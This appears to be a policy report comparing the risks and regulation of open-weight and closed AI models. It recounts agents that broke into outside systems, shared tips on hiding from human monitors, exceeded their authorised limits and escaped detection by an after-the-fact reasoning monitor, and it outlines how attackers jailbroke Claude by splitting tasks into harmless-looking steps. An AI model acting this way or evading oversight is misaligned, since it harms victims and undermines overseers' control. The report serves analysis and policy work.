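The delay was shortest in the one case where the victim noticed first, but even then OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. If they had stopped it and worked out what the agents were doing, they would have had two weeks to prevent the worst of the break-in.

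Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public admission. Its first search missed the January break-in, which it found only while collecting records for METR. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the first three incidents, and that it had not answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

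Better monitoring may not solve this problem by itself. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors that could block a model's actions as they happened worked reliably. But a type that checks a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

Telling the victims took even longer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by August 12, but the company did not report it until September 10, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in on September 19. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but should have spoken up much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled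 over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI did not disclose that AI agents had taken over a wiki until outsiders had written about it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. This suggests that someone at the company knew about the activity well before September, when OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public.

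Outside checks have been limited too. Redwood Research says its investigation with METR mostly covered July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response were out of scope. US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports in a letter to OpenAI that the company had restricted independent auditing. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including records from outside the period of the incidents and permission for staff to share confidential information.

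Closed developers have the means to find and stop a dangerous model, but in 2026 they often used them late, and sometimes only after someone else had raised the alarm. Having those means is still better than not having them, though how much better depends on how hard the developer looks for dangerous models.

### Why the record may undercount open models

Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until five days after it announced the attack. Its disclosure says the attacker might have been using either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The public knows the answer because OpenAI had records to check and reported what it found.

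In the Medicare case, Kwon agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" by the Australians without OpenAI's email. If a private user of an open-weight model had done the same thing, no one would have emailed the government, and it might still not know.

Suppose, in an invented example, that closed models cause 10 break-ins in a year and investigators identify the model in 8 of them. Open models cause 20, but victims notice only 10 of these, and investigators identify the model in 2. The public record would then show four times as many break-ins attributed to closed models, although open models had caused twice as many. In reality, closed models could just as well have caused more, and nobody could tell which was true from the public record alone.

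The incident record is also incomplete for closed models. The number of known incidents rose sharply after July largely because developers started looking, and each developer decides which incidents are serious enough to report. The dates of entries can also differ from the dates of the incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, is dated September but describes break-ins that took place between April and July. Someone counting entries by month could therefore mistake an increase in reporting for an increase in attacks.

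### Spies as customers, and spies as thieves

The incidents described so far were accidents, but people also misuse closed models on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking steps and told Claude that it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

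Anthropic's monitoring did eventually detect the group, in September 2025. The company closed the group's accounts over about ten days and warned victims, though for some the warning came too late.

The spies used Claude even though its owner could watch them, probably because it was better at the job than any model they could download, or easier to use. As open models improve, careful spies have less reason to take that risk, so closed developers could catch fewer attacks even if the total rises.

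A government could steal a closed model's weights instead of renting access, and then use the model without being watched. It would also have the model straight away, while others waited for an open model to catch up. If the chance of theft is 5% each month and open models are six months behind, the chance that a thief gets the weights before an open equivalent appears is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). Keeping the weights closed would still help in the other 74% of cases, while publishing them at once would give everyone the model on the first day.

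The 5% is a guess, and there is little public evidence for a better number. Anthropic lists preventing the theft of its models among its main security goals. OpenAI says it is tightening control over access to weights after its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig has found ransomware that targets trained AI models on companies' networks. The attackers seem to want a ransom for models that are expensive to replace, not to use the models themselves.

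Weight theft is a good reason to worry about security at closed laboratories, but it does little to support open release, because publishing weights makes them available to everyone, including potential thieves.

### When closed models refused to help Hugging Face

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. It first sent the events to leading closed models through the developers' services. The safeguards blocked the requests because they contained many real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

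Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis also didn't send the attackers' data or the stolen login details outside the company. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents were attacking it, although neither company knew that yet.

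People soon drew larger conclusions from the case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders need the same abilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those abilities. His company distributes open models, so he has a commercial interest in this view. The company was more careful in its disclosure, where it wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

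The case shows that safeguards on a closed service can fail a legitimate defender who is responding to an intrusion, and that an open model was good enough to take over. It also shows that defenders should have a model ready before they need it. But Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the logs. A separate system had already detected the intrusion, and the company still had to repair the flaws and replace the login details. Many smaller victims would not have the hardware or the engineers to do the same.

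A closed developer could avoid the refusals by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their strongest hacking models, but the victim would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company. One success also can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Determining that would require knowing how many attacks the same models had made possible, and private users don't report those.

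### Power over customers, governments and information

The refusals also show how much power a closed developer has over its customers. It decides what they may do with a model and what they pay for it, and can change either later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander contrasts "free yeomen", who own their AI, with "corporate serfs", who use one on a company's terms. He thinks a model can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, though he sees other, harder ways for people to avoid becoming serfs.

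Sacks calls the leading closed laboratories a "duopoly" in revenue from AI models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, though he was campaigning against limits on open models at the time. These laboratories have less power than their revenue suggests, because customers can easily switch to open models. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year.

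When only a few companies control the leading models, a government can easily stop a dangerous model from being distributed, but it can just as easily cut off users for political reasons. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that users could get past Fable's safeguards against use for hacking.

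A company can also have power over a government. Australia learned from OpenAI that its own portal had a security hole. Documents described by Information Age show that government staff worried the company might announce the break-in before ministers were ready. The chief security officer of the agency that runs Medicare wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government was relying on a company it might want to punish, both for the facts and for some say over when the public heard them.

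Closed developers know what their users ask, what their models answer and which accidents happen inside the company. A developer that publishes its weights knows less about how people use its models, but publication does nothing about internal accidents, and the developer can be just as secretive about what its models did before release.

If risk includes the power of a few companies, Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, oversimplifies when he says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". But nobody has a good way to weigh that power against break-ins or biological weapons, and the two dangers can require opposite measures. Closing every capable model would give a few developers more control over their customers, but if every model were published, criminals would have the same freedom as Revolut.

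## How current rules treat open and closed models

Lawmakers can sort AI models by what they can do, by whether their weights are public, or by the country they come from. The European Union mainly sorts them by ability, which it estimates from the computing power used to train them. The US government's voluntary testing programme covers only closed models, and most American measures that would burden open models concern Chinese ones. China has encouraged its companies to publish weights but is now considering limits for the most advanced models.

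### The two thresholds in the EU AI Act

Training a typical language model takes about six arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, per weight for each token of training text. Roughly two process the text and four work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 12 trillion).

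The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing power to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that do only one job well and for models below it that do many.

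The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and end if the Commission accepts this argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

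Both thresholds are the same for open and closed models, but the duties can differ. The table compares two pairs of models, one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 3 × 10²⁵.

| Duty of the developer | Closed, 5 × 10²⁴ | Open, 5 × 10²⁴ | Closed, 3 × 10²⁵ | Open, 3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
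| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft | No | No | Yes | Yes |

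### Smaller open models have fewer duties

The developer of a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has up to five duties, while the developer of an open model trained with the same amount of compute has two. To qualify for this exemption, the open model needs a licence that lets people use, change and distribute it "without monetisation". Its developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

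Some popular open-weight models may not qualify. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a licence doesn't give everyone free use of the model, so the developer would probably have to meet all five duties.

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature. This is only partly convincing. Anyone can inspect a published model's architecture, but the weights reveal little or nothing about the training process, the data used for training and testing, or energy consumption, all of which a closed developer must document. The developer of a smaller open model does not have to explain to companies that build products on it how it trained or tested the model.

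### Larger open models have the same duties

At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the exemption no longer applies, and the two developers have identical duties. The effort these take may still differ.

Reducing systemic risk is probably harder for developers of open models. A closed developer can cite its identity checks, filters and account bans, but an open developer would have to show that its model is safe enough without them, perhaps by filtering the training data or testing a copy without safeguards.

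Developers of open models may find incident reporting easier, but only because they have no records of how people use private copies and so will hear of fewer incidents. The duty to prevent theft of the weights matters before release but loses most of its purpose once anyone can download them.

The AI Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. The Commission treats internal use like a release if the model is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if its use affects people's rights. A model that writes code for a company's products might meet that test. The experimental OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face might not meet it, because OpenAI was still training them and did not plan to release them. In that case, the Act would not cover some of the accidents that people fear most from closed developers.

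### A firm that fine-tunes the larger model

A firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose a firm spends $4,000 on fine-tuning a model. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the firm gets 2,000 hours and about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The firm would need to spend about $14 million to cross the threshold for a model developer's duties, so it has none of them. It may have other duties if it uses the model for a sensitive purpose such as hiring.

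The House committees write that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model. A firm could therefore turn a model that refuses to write malware into one that complies, and the law would still not count the firm as the developer of the modified model. The computing power used for a change reflects how much work went into it, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. The Commission's motive is reasonable, because people publish huge numbers of small modifications and nobody could supervise them all.

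The one-third test also has some odd results. A firm that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the larger model has no duties, while a firm that trains a closed model from scratch with little more than half as much has up to five duties. But the test does cover the most heavily modified models. If Anysphere really used three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, it used nine times the limit and would count as a developer if it offers the model in the EU. It would need to document only its own changes and new training data.

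The same test applies to a firm that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service. But that developer can see the training examples and refuse to run the modified model, so the rules' light treatment of those who modify models matters more for open models.

The AI Act treats open models more lightly than closed ones below 10²⁵ FLOP and equally above it, and none of its duties apply only to open models. In practice, developers of large open models could still find it harder to comply, depending on how much protection against misuse the Commission expects from developers that can't monitor their users.

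### The Code of Practice and the power to fine

The easiest way for a developer to show that it meets these duties is to follow the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and a developer can use other methods if it explains to the Commission why they are adequate. The Commission's AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would assume good faith from developers that had signed the Code but not yet carried out all of it, and would help them do so.

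The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. A company can avoid this work by retiring an old closed model before the deadline, but the developer of an open model from early 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, can take down its own download page and still not remove the copies that other people have.

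Fines are also a weaker threat to some developers than to others. Google has offices and customers all over Europe, while a Chinese startup that posts its weights on Hugging Face may have neither. A free download still counts as placing a model on the EU market, so the startup must appoint a representative in the EU if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This gives the Commission a point of contact, but not necessarily any assets from which to collect a fine. Equal duties could therefore still mean weaker enforcement against foreign developers of open models.

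Some of these details could change. The one-third test comes from the Commission's guidelines, which show how it intends to enforce the Act but are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

### The American federal framework leaves out open models

In the United States, federal testing of new models is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order's section on this testing does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing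 or publishing models.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework for carrying it out does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the version that officials showed to companies in August defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. During the review, the developer of a covered model must store it in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

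A developer could do all of this with an open model before publishing the weights, so there is no obvious technical reason to leave such models out. Politics probably explains their exclusion better. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the administration seems to fear a few dominant closed companies more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, adds that a voluntary programme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, since their developers have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill.

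The exclusion may be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later, Wired reported that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they matched the best closed ones, according to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian news article. Participation would still be voluntary. By early December, there was no public sign that the change had taken effect.

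Outsiders can't easily judge how well the programme works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret in September, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

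Public testing has shrunk as well. CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This weakens oversight of open models more than closed ones, because the secret reviews don't cover open models and CAISI's published assessments were the main federal check on what they could do.

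The harshest federal action against particular models in 2026 also applied to closed ones. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the controls around the end of June. The controls could work only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

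More federal rules may follow. On October 4 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, is considering compulsory incident reports. Clayton holds developers responsible when their products hack someone, but this principle is harder to apply to open models because the person running the model may have altered it. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he has also said open models can serve "nefarious" purposes once they are public, but he hasn't proposed a separate rule for them.

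### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

State laws have gone further than federal ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the California law would not cover either of the 3 × 10²⁵ models in the example. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model internally, and for keeping unreleased weights secure.

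SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes that include modification and copying, which covers publishing weights for download. The law's revenue test does tend to exclude startups that give their models away, but it wouldn't exclude Meta or Nvidia, which also publish weights.

The California law also has its own version of marginal risk. It disregards dangerous information from a model if people can already get much the same information publicly from a source that isn't a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites, but not a rival's model that is already online. Otherwise, each new release could make the next one look harmless.

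New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and neither law exempts open-weight models. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

Congress could still override all three state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would replace them with federal rules based on what a system can do. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which will strengthen her position from January.

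### American measures against Chinese models

Many American proposals that seem to be about open models are actually about Chinese ones. Three companies with customer-service chatbots can illustrate the difference. The first runs Alibaba's open-weight Qwen on its own servers, the second runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron, and the third rents a closed Alibaba model. A rule on open models would apply to the first two companies, while a rule on Chinese models would apply to the first and third.

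| Measure | What it is aimed at | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | One Chinese developer | In force |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models, warns about those of foreign adversaries | A bill |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | Mostly Chinese origin | Proposals |
| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Chinese origin | Under discussion |

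The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would favour open models if they are American. According to *GT Voice*, a comment in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the bill promotes the use of qualified open models in trade and requires regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The newspaper accuses Congress of double standards. That is a fair description, though Congress might reply that a model's origin is itself a risk. Congress "advanced" the bill on September 1, which does not mean the bill passed, and it will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

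The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere published their recommendations on November 20. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. The ban in federal systems would extend an order, made public in October, that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems.

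The committees also want more American open-weight models. They propose a national programme that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and a legal way to train on the outputs of leading closed models. Uren notes that OpenAI and Anthropic would hate the last idea. He supports the programme but finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of Chinese models, since their warning that ordinary tests may miss security problems applies to any AI system.

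The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about hidden dependence, but replacing a model is often much easier, as DoorDash's answers to the committees suggest.

A ban on official use protects agencies from a faulty or manipulated model, but it does little to stop someone from using the model to attack others. The committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from federal offices would not have stopped that attacker. The origin of the weights hardly matters for misuse, because an equally capable American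 open model would have worked too.

The Trump administration is considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to three people cited in a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in November. The aim is to discourage companies from relying on those models without banning them. It is unclear whether the idea has much support, and no rule exists yet. In the example of the three chatbots, presumably only the first and third companies would have to disclose the model they use.

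Some companies are already responding to the pressure. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own AI models, so Cursor may also have commercial reasons to switch.

The government has harsher tools that it has not used against open weights. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods. Axios reports that officials considered using it to cut off access to Chinese models. But the House committees say that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 in July. The listing evidently hasn't stopped Americans from running weights that are already public.

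### China's support for open release, and signs of limits

China's government has promoted open models more actively than any other government has. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China. The House committees say the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses.

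The committees conclude that Beijing wants to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning products that customers find hard to stop using. The quote supports the committees' conclusion, but the researchers do not necessarily speak for the government. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights, such as winning users who would not trust a service run from China.

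China's support for open models may have limits. In 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that could restrict sending the most advanced models abroad while leaving some online services unrestricted. If adopted in that form, the controls would treat published weights more strictly than closed services, which neither the EU nor the US federal government does. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, though it may have had its own reasons, such as wanting to charge for access.

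As of early December, the controls were still a proposal. If China adopts them, Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it already has, because neither Beijing nor Alibaba can withdraw those copies. But it would lose access to the weights of newer versions, so it would have to rent access to those versions from a Chinese company or switch to another developer. The American committees fear that kind of dependence, but here it would result from China closing its models.

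## Which rules could work for open and for closed models

A good rule would limit the danger from both open and closed models, and still leave a usable model for a hospital that has to run its own because it won't let patient records leave the building. The rule would have to work for GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and whose developer is in China, beyond the reach of most European and American regulators. It would also have to work for models that never go on sale, such as the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

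The table therefore shows whether each proposal covers weights published abroad and a closed developer's internal use of its models, and how it burdens people who mean no harm.

| Proposal | Weights published abroad | Internal use of closed models | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at a set level of ability | Only if the developer wants customers in the country | Only if the duty starts before release | Some delay |
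| Staged release | Only if the developer cooperates | No | Weeks or months of delay |
| Tiers of user access | No, once anyone can download them | No | Identity checks; no private copies of the best models |
| Duties on repositories and hosts | Copies on their sites and servers | No | Identity checks, less privacy |
| US export controls on models | No | Only foreign employees | Sudden loss of access |
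| US export controls on chips | Future models, not existing ones | No | Licences for some foreign data centres |
| Liability | Rarely | Yes, if outsiders suffer harm | Probably fewer open releases |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Only by offering an alternative | No | Possibly weaker competition |
| Rules on harmful use | Yes, if the user is within reach | In part | Checks on a few dangerous goods |
| Funding for defenders | Yes | Yes, if an accident becomes an attack | Taxes |

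Rules on harmful use and funding for defenders have the widest reach, but neither stops anyone from building or publishing a dangerous model.

### Tests at a set level of ability

The least divisive proposal is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Amodei wants this, and so do some people who defend open models. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says these models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for openness by default, yet accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented release decision.

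The proposals agree less about what should follow a bad result. The AI Frontiers rule would restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that can't be reduced by less burdensome means. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, the first rule would allow publication and the second would prevent it.

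The same test can also give different results for open and closed release. Suppose a regulator allows a model to help with at most 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, and one model helps with 40% of them without its developer's filters but only 3% with them. The developer could then sell filtered access to the model but could not publish its weights. It should also have to show that the weights are well guarded, since a thief could run the model without the filters.

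Tse and colleagues correct for the same problem by recommending that open models count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, measured on the released version. A regulator should be careful about combining the two corrections, because if it tests a copy that experts have already trained for harm and also lowers that level, it partly counts the same risk twice.

A duty to test models before release would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. To cover such a case, the duty would have to start when a model in training reaches a set level of ability, or before it gets tools that could affect outsiders.

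A foreign developer that posts its weights and seeks no customers in the country can ignore the duty. The regulator can still download the model, test it and warn people, but it can't prevent the release.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections regardless. A duty to test and report would probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to get permission.

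### What 76 experts favoured in 2024

Outside testing was already popular with experts two years ago. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) collected measures from earlier literature, tested 37 of them with 15 people around a workshop in California, and settled on 27. They then asked 76 experts whether each would effectively reduce four risks named in the EU AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

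The table lists the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritized, with the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed across the four risks. The last column adds how each measure fits an open-weight model.

| Measure | Agreement | Use for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Limited, because nobody has records of private copies |
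| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Full |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Full, inside the company |
| Outside review of how a developer tests | 63–83% | Full |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Full |
| Company structures such as board risk committees | 59–79% | Full, inside the company |
| Limits, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% | Only until release |
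| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Each user decides |

At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. But the agreement figures show how many experts expected a measure to work, not how much it would reduce the risk. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. Those are the hardest conditions to meet for a model published abroad.

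Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers would find practical. It was also done before the break-ins of 2026, and the experts might choose differently now. Still, most of the measures they preferred apply before a model is released, so these measures work about as well for open models as for closed ones.

### Staged release and tiers of users

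Uuk and colleagues describe staged release as starting with a few users and applications, then widening access as monitoring builds confidence. Under their definition, the developer of an open model would have to offer limited access on its own service before letting anyone download the model. Z.ai roughly followed this pattern with GLM-5.3.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, propose sorting open-weight models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer may publish a green model with ordinary documentation and safety practices. It should release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. If a published model turns out to be red, the response has to come from hosts, defenders and governments.

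Staged release places little burden on honest users, who mostly have to wait, but it is useful only if someone learns something during the wait and can act on it. The developer should say in advance which findings would stop publication. Otherwise the stage only delays publication, and the developer will be under pressure to publish on the promised date.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would have regulators decide who may use which models. Anyone could use small models for education, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models under conditions, such as registration, that become stricter as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them.

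Regulators would assign a model to a tier based on its ability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. A mathematics tutor that can act on outside systems for hours without supervision would probably be in the top tier, even if its developer sells it to schools.

This is a sensible way to decide who gets access to a new closed model, but it has little effect on a model whose weights are already public. A regulator could place GLM-5.3 in the top tier, but people would still have their copies. The hospital would then have to choose between sending records to an outside service and using a weaker model.

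### Repositories and cloud hosts

Much of the use of open models goes through companies that regulators can identify. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. Tse and colleagues also see identity checks and monitoring by these firms as the main controls left once a model's weights are public.

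A repository such as Hugging Face can track who downloads a model but not what people do with it afterwards, and a cloud company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know which model its customers run. It would therefore make sense to require monitoring only from companies that run models for customers, and to ask the others to check identities or remove models.

Repositories can't test every model they store. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hugging Face holds 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. If a safety test took one machine an hour, testing all of them would take about 17 years. A hundred machines could do it in nine weeks, but people would upload more models in the meantime. A repository could instead test the most downloaded derivatives and those advertised in their descriptions as lacking safeguards.

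Tse and colleagues note that people who upload a modified model don't reliably keep the original's limits on use. Like takedowns, these duties would mostly stop casual misusers, and they would reduce privacy for everyone who uses the sites.

### Export controls on models

The US government has also tried to control exports of the models themselves. A rule from January 2025 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule did not cover published weights. A company therefore needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The government soon said it would not enforce the rule.

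On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came in an unpublished letter and that a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" two weeks later. Fable 5 became available again on July 1 with more safeguards.

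The legal basis for the control is uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter relied partly on a 2018 law about technologies essential to national security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether letting someone use a model on the developer's servers counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the underlying technology. Letting a foreign employee handle the weights is more clearly an export, so the control might cover a small part of internal use.

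The order placed a heavy burden on honest users, and controls on open models would have drawbacks too. Just Security argues that export controls on these models would do little about domestic misuse and would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are.

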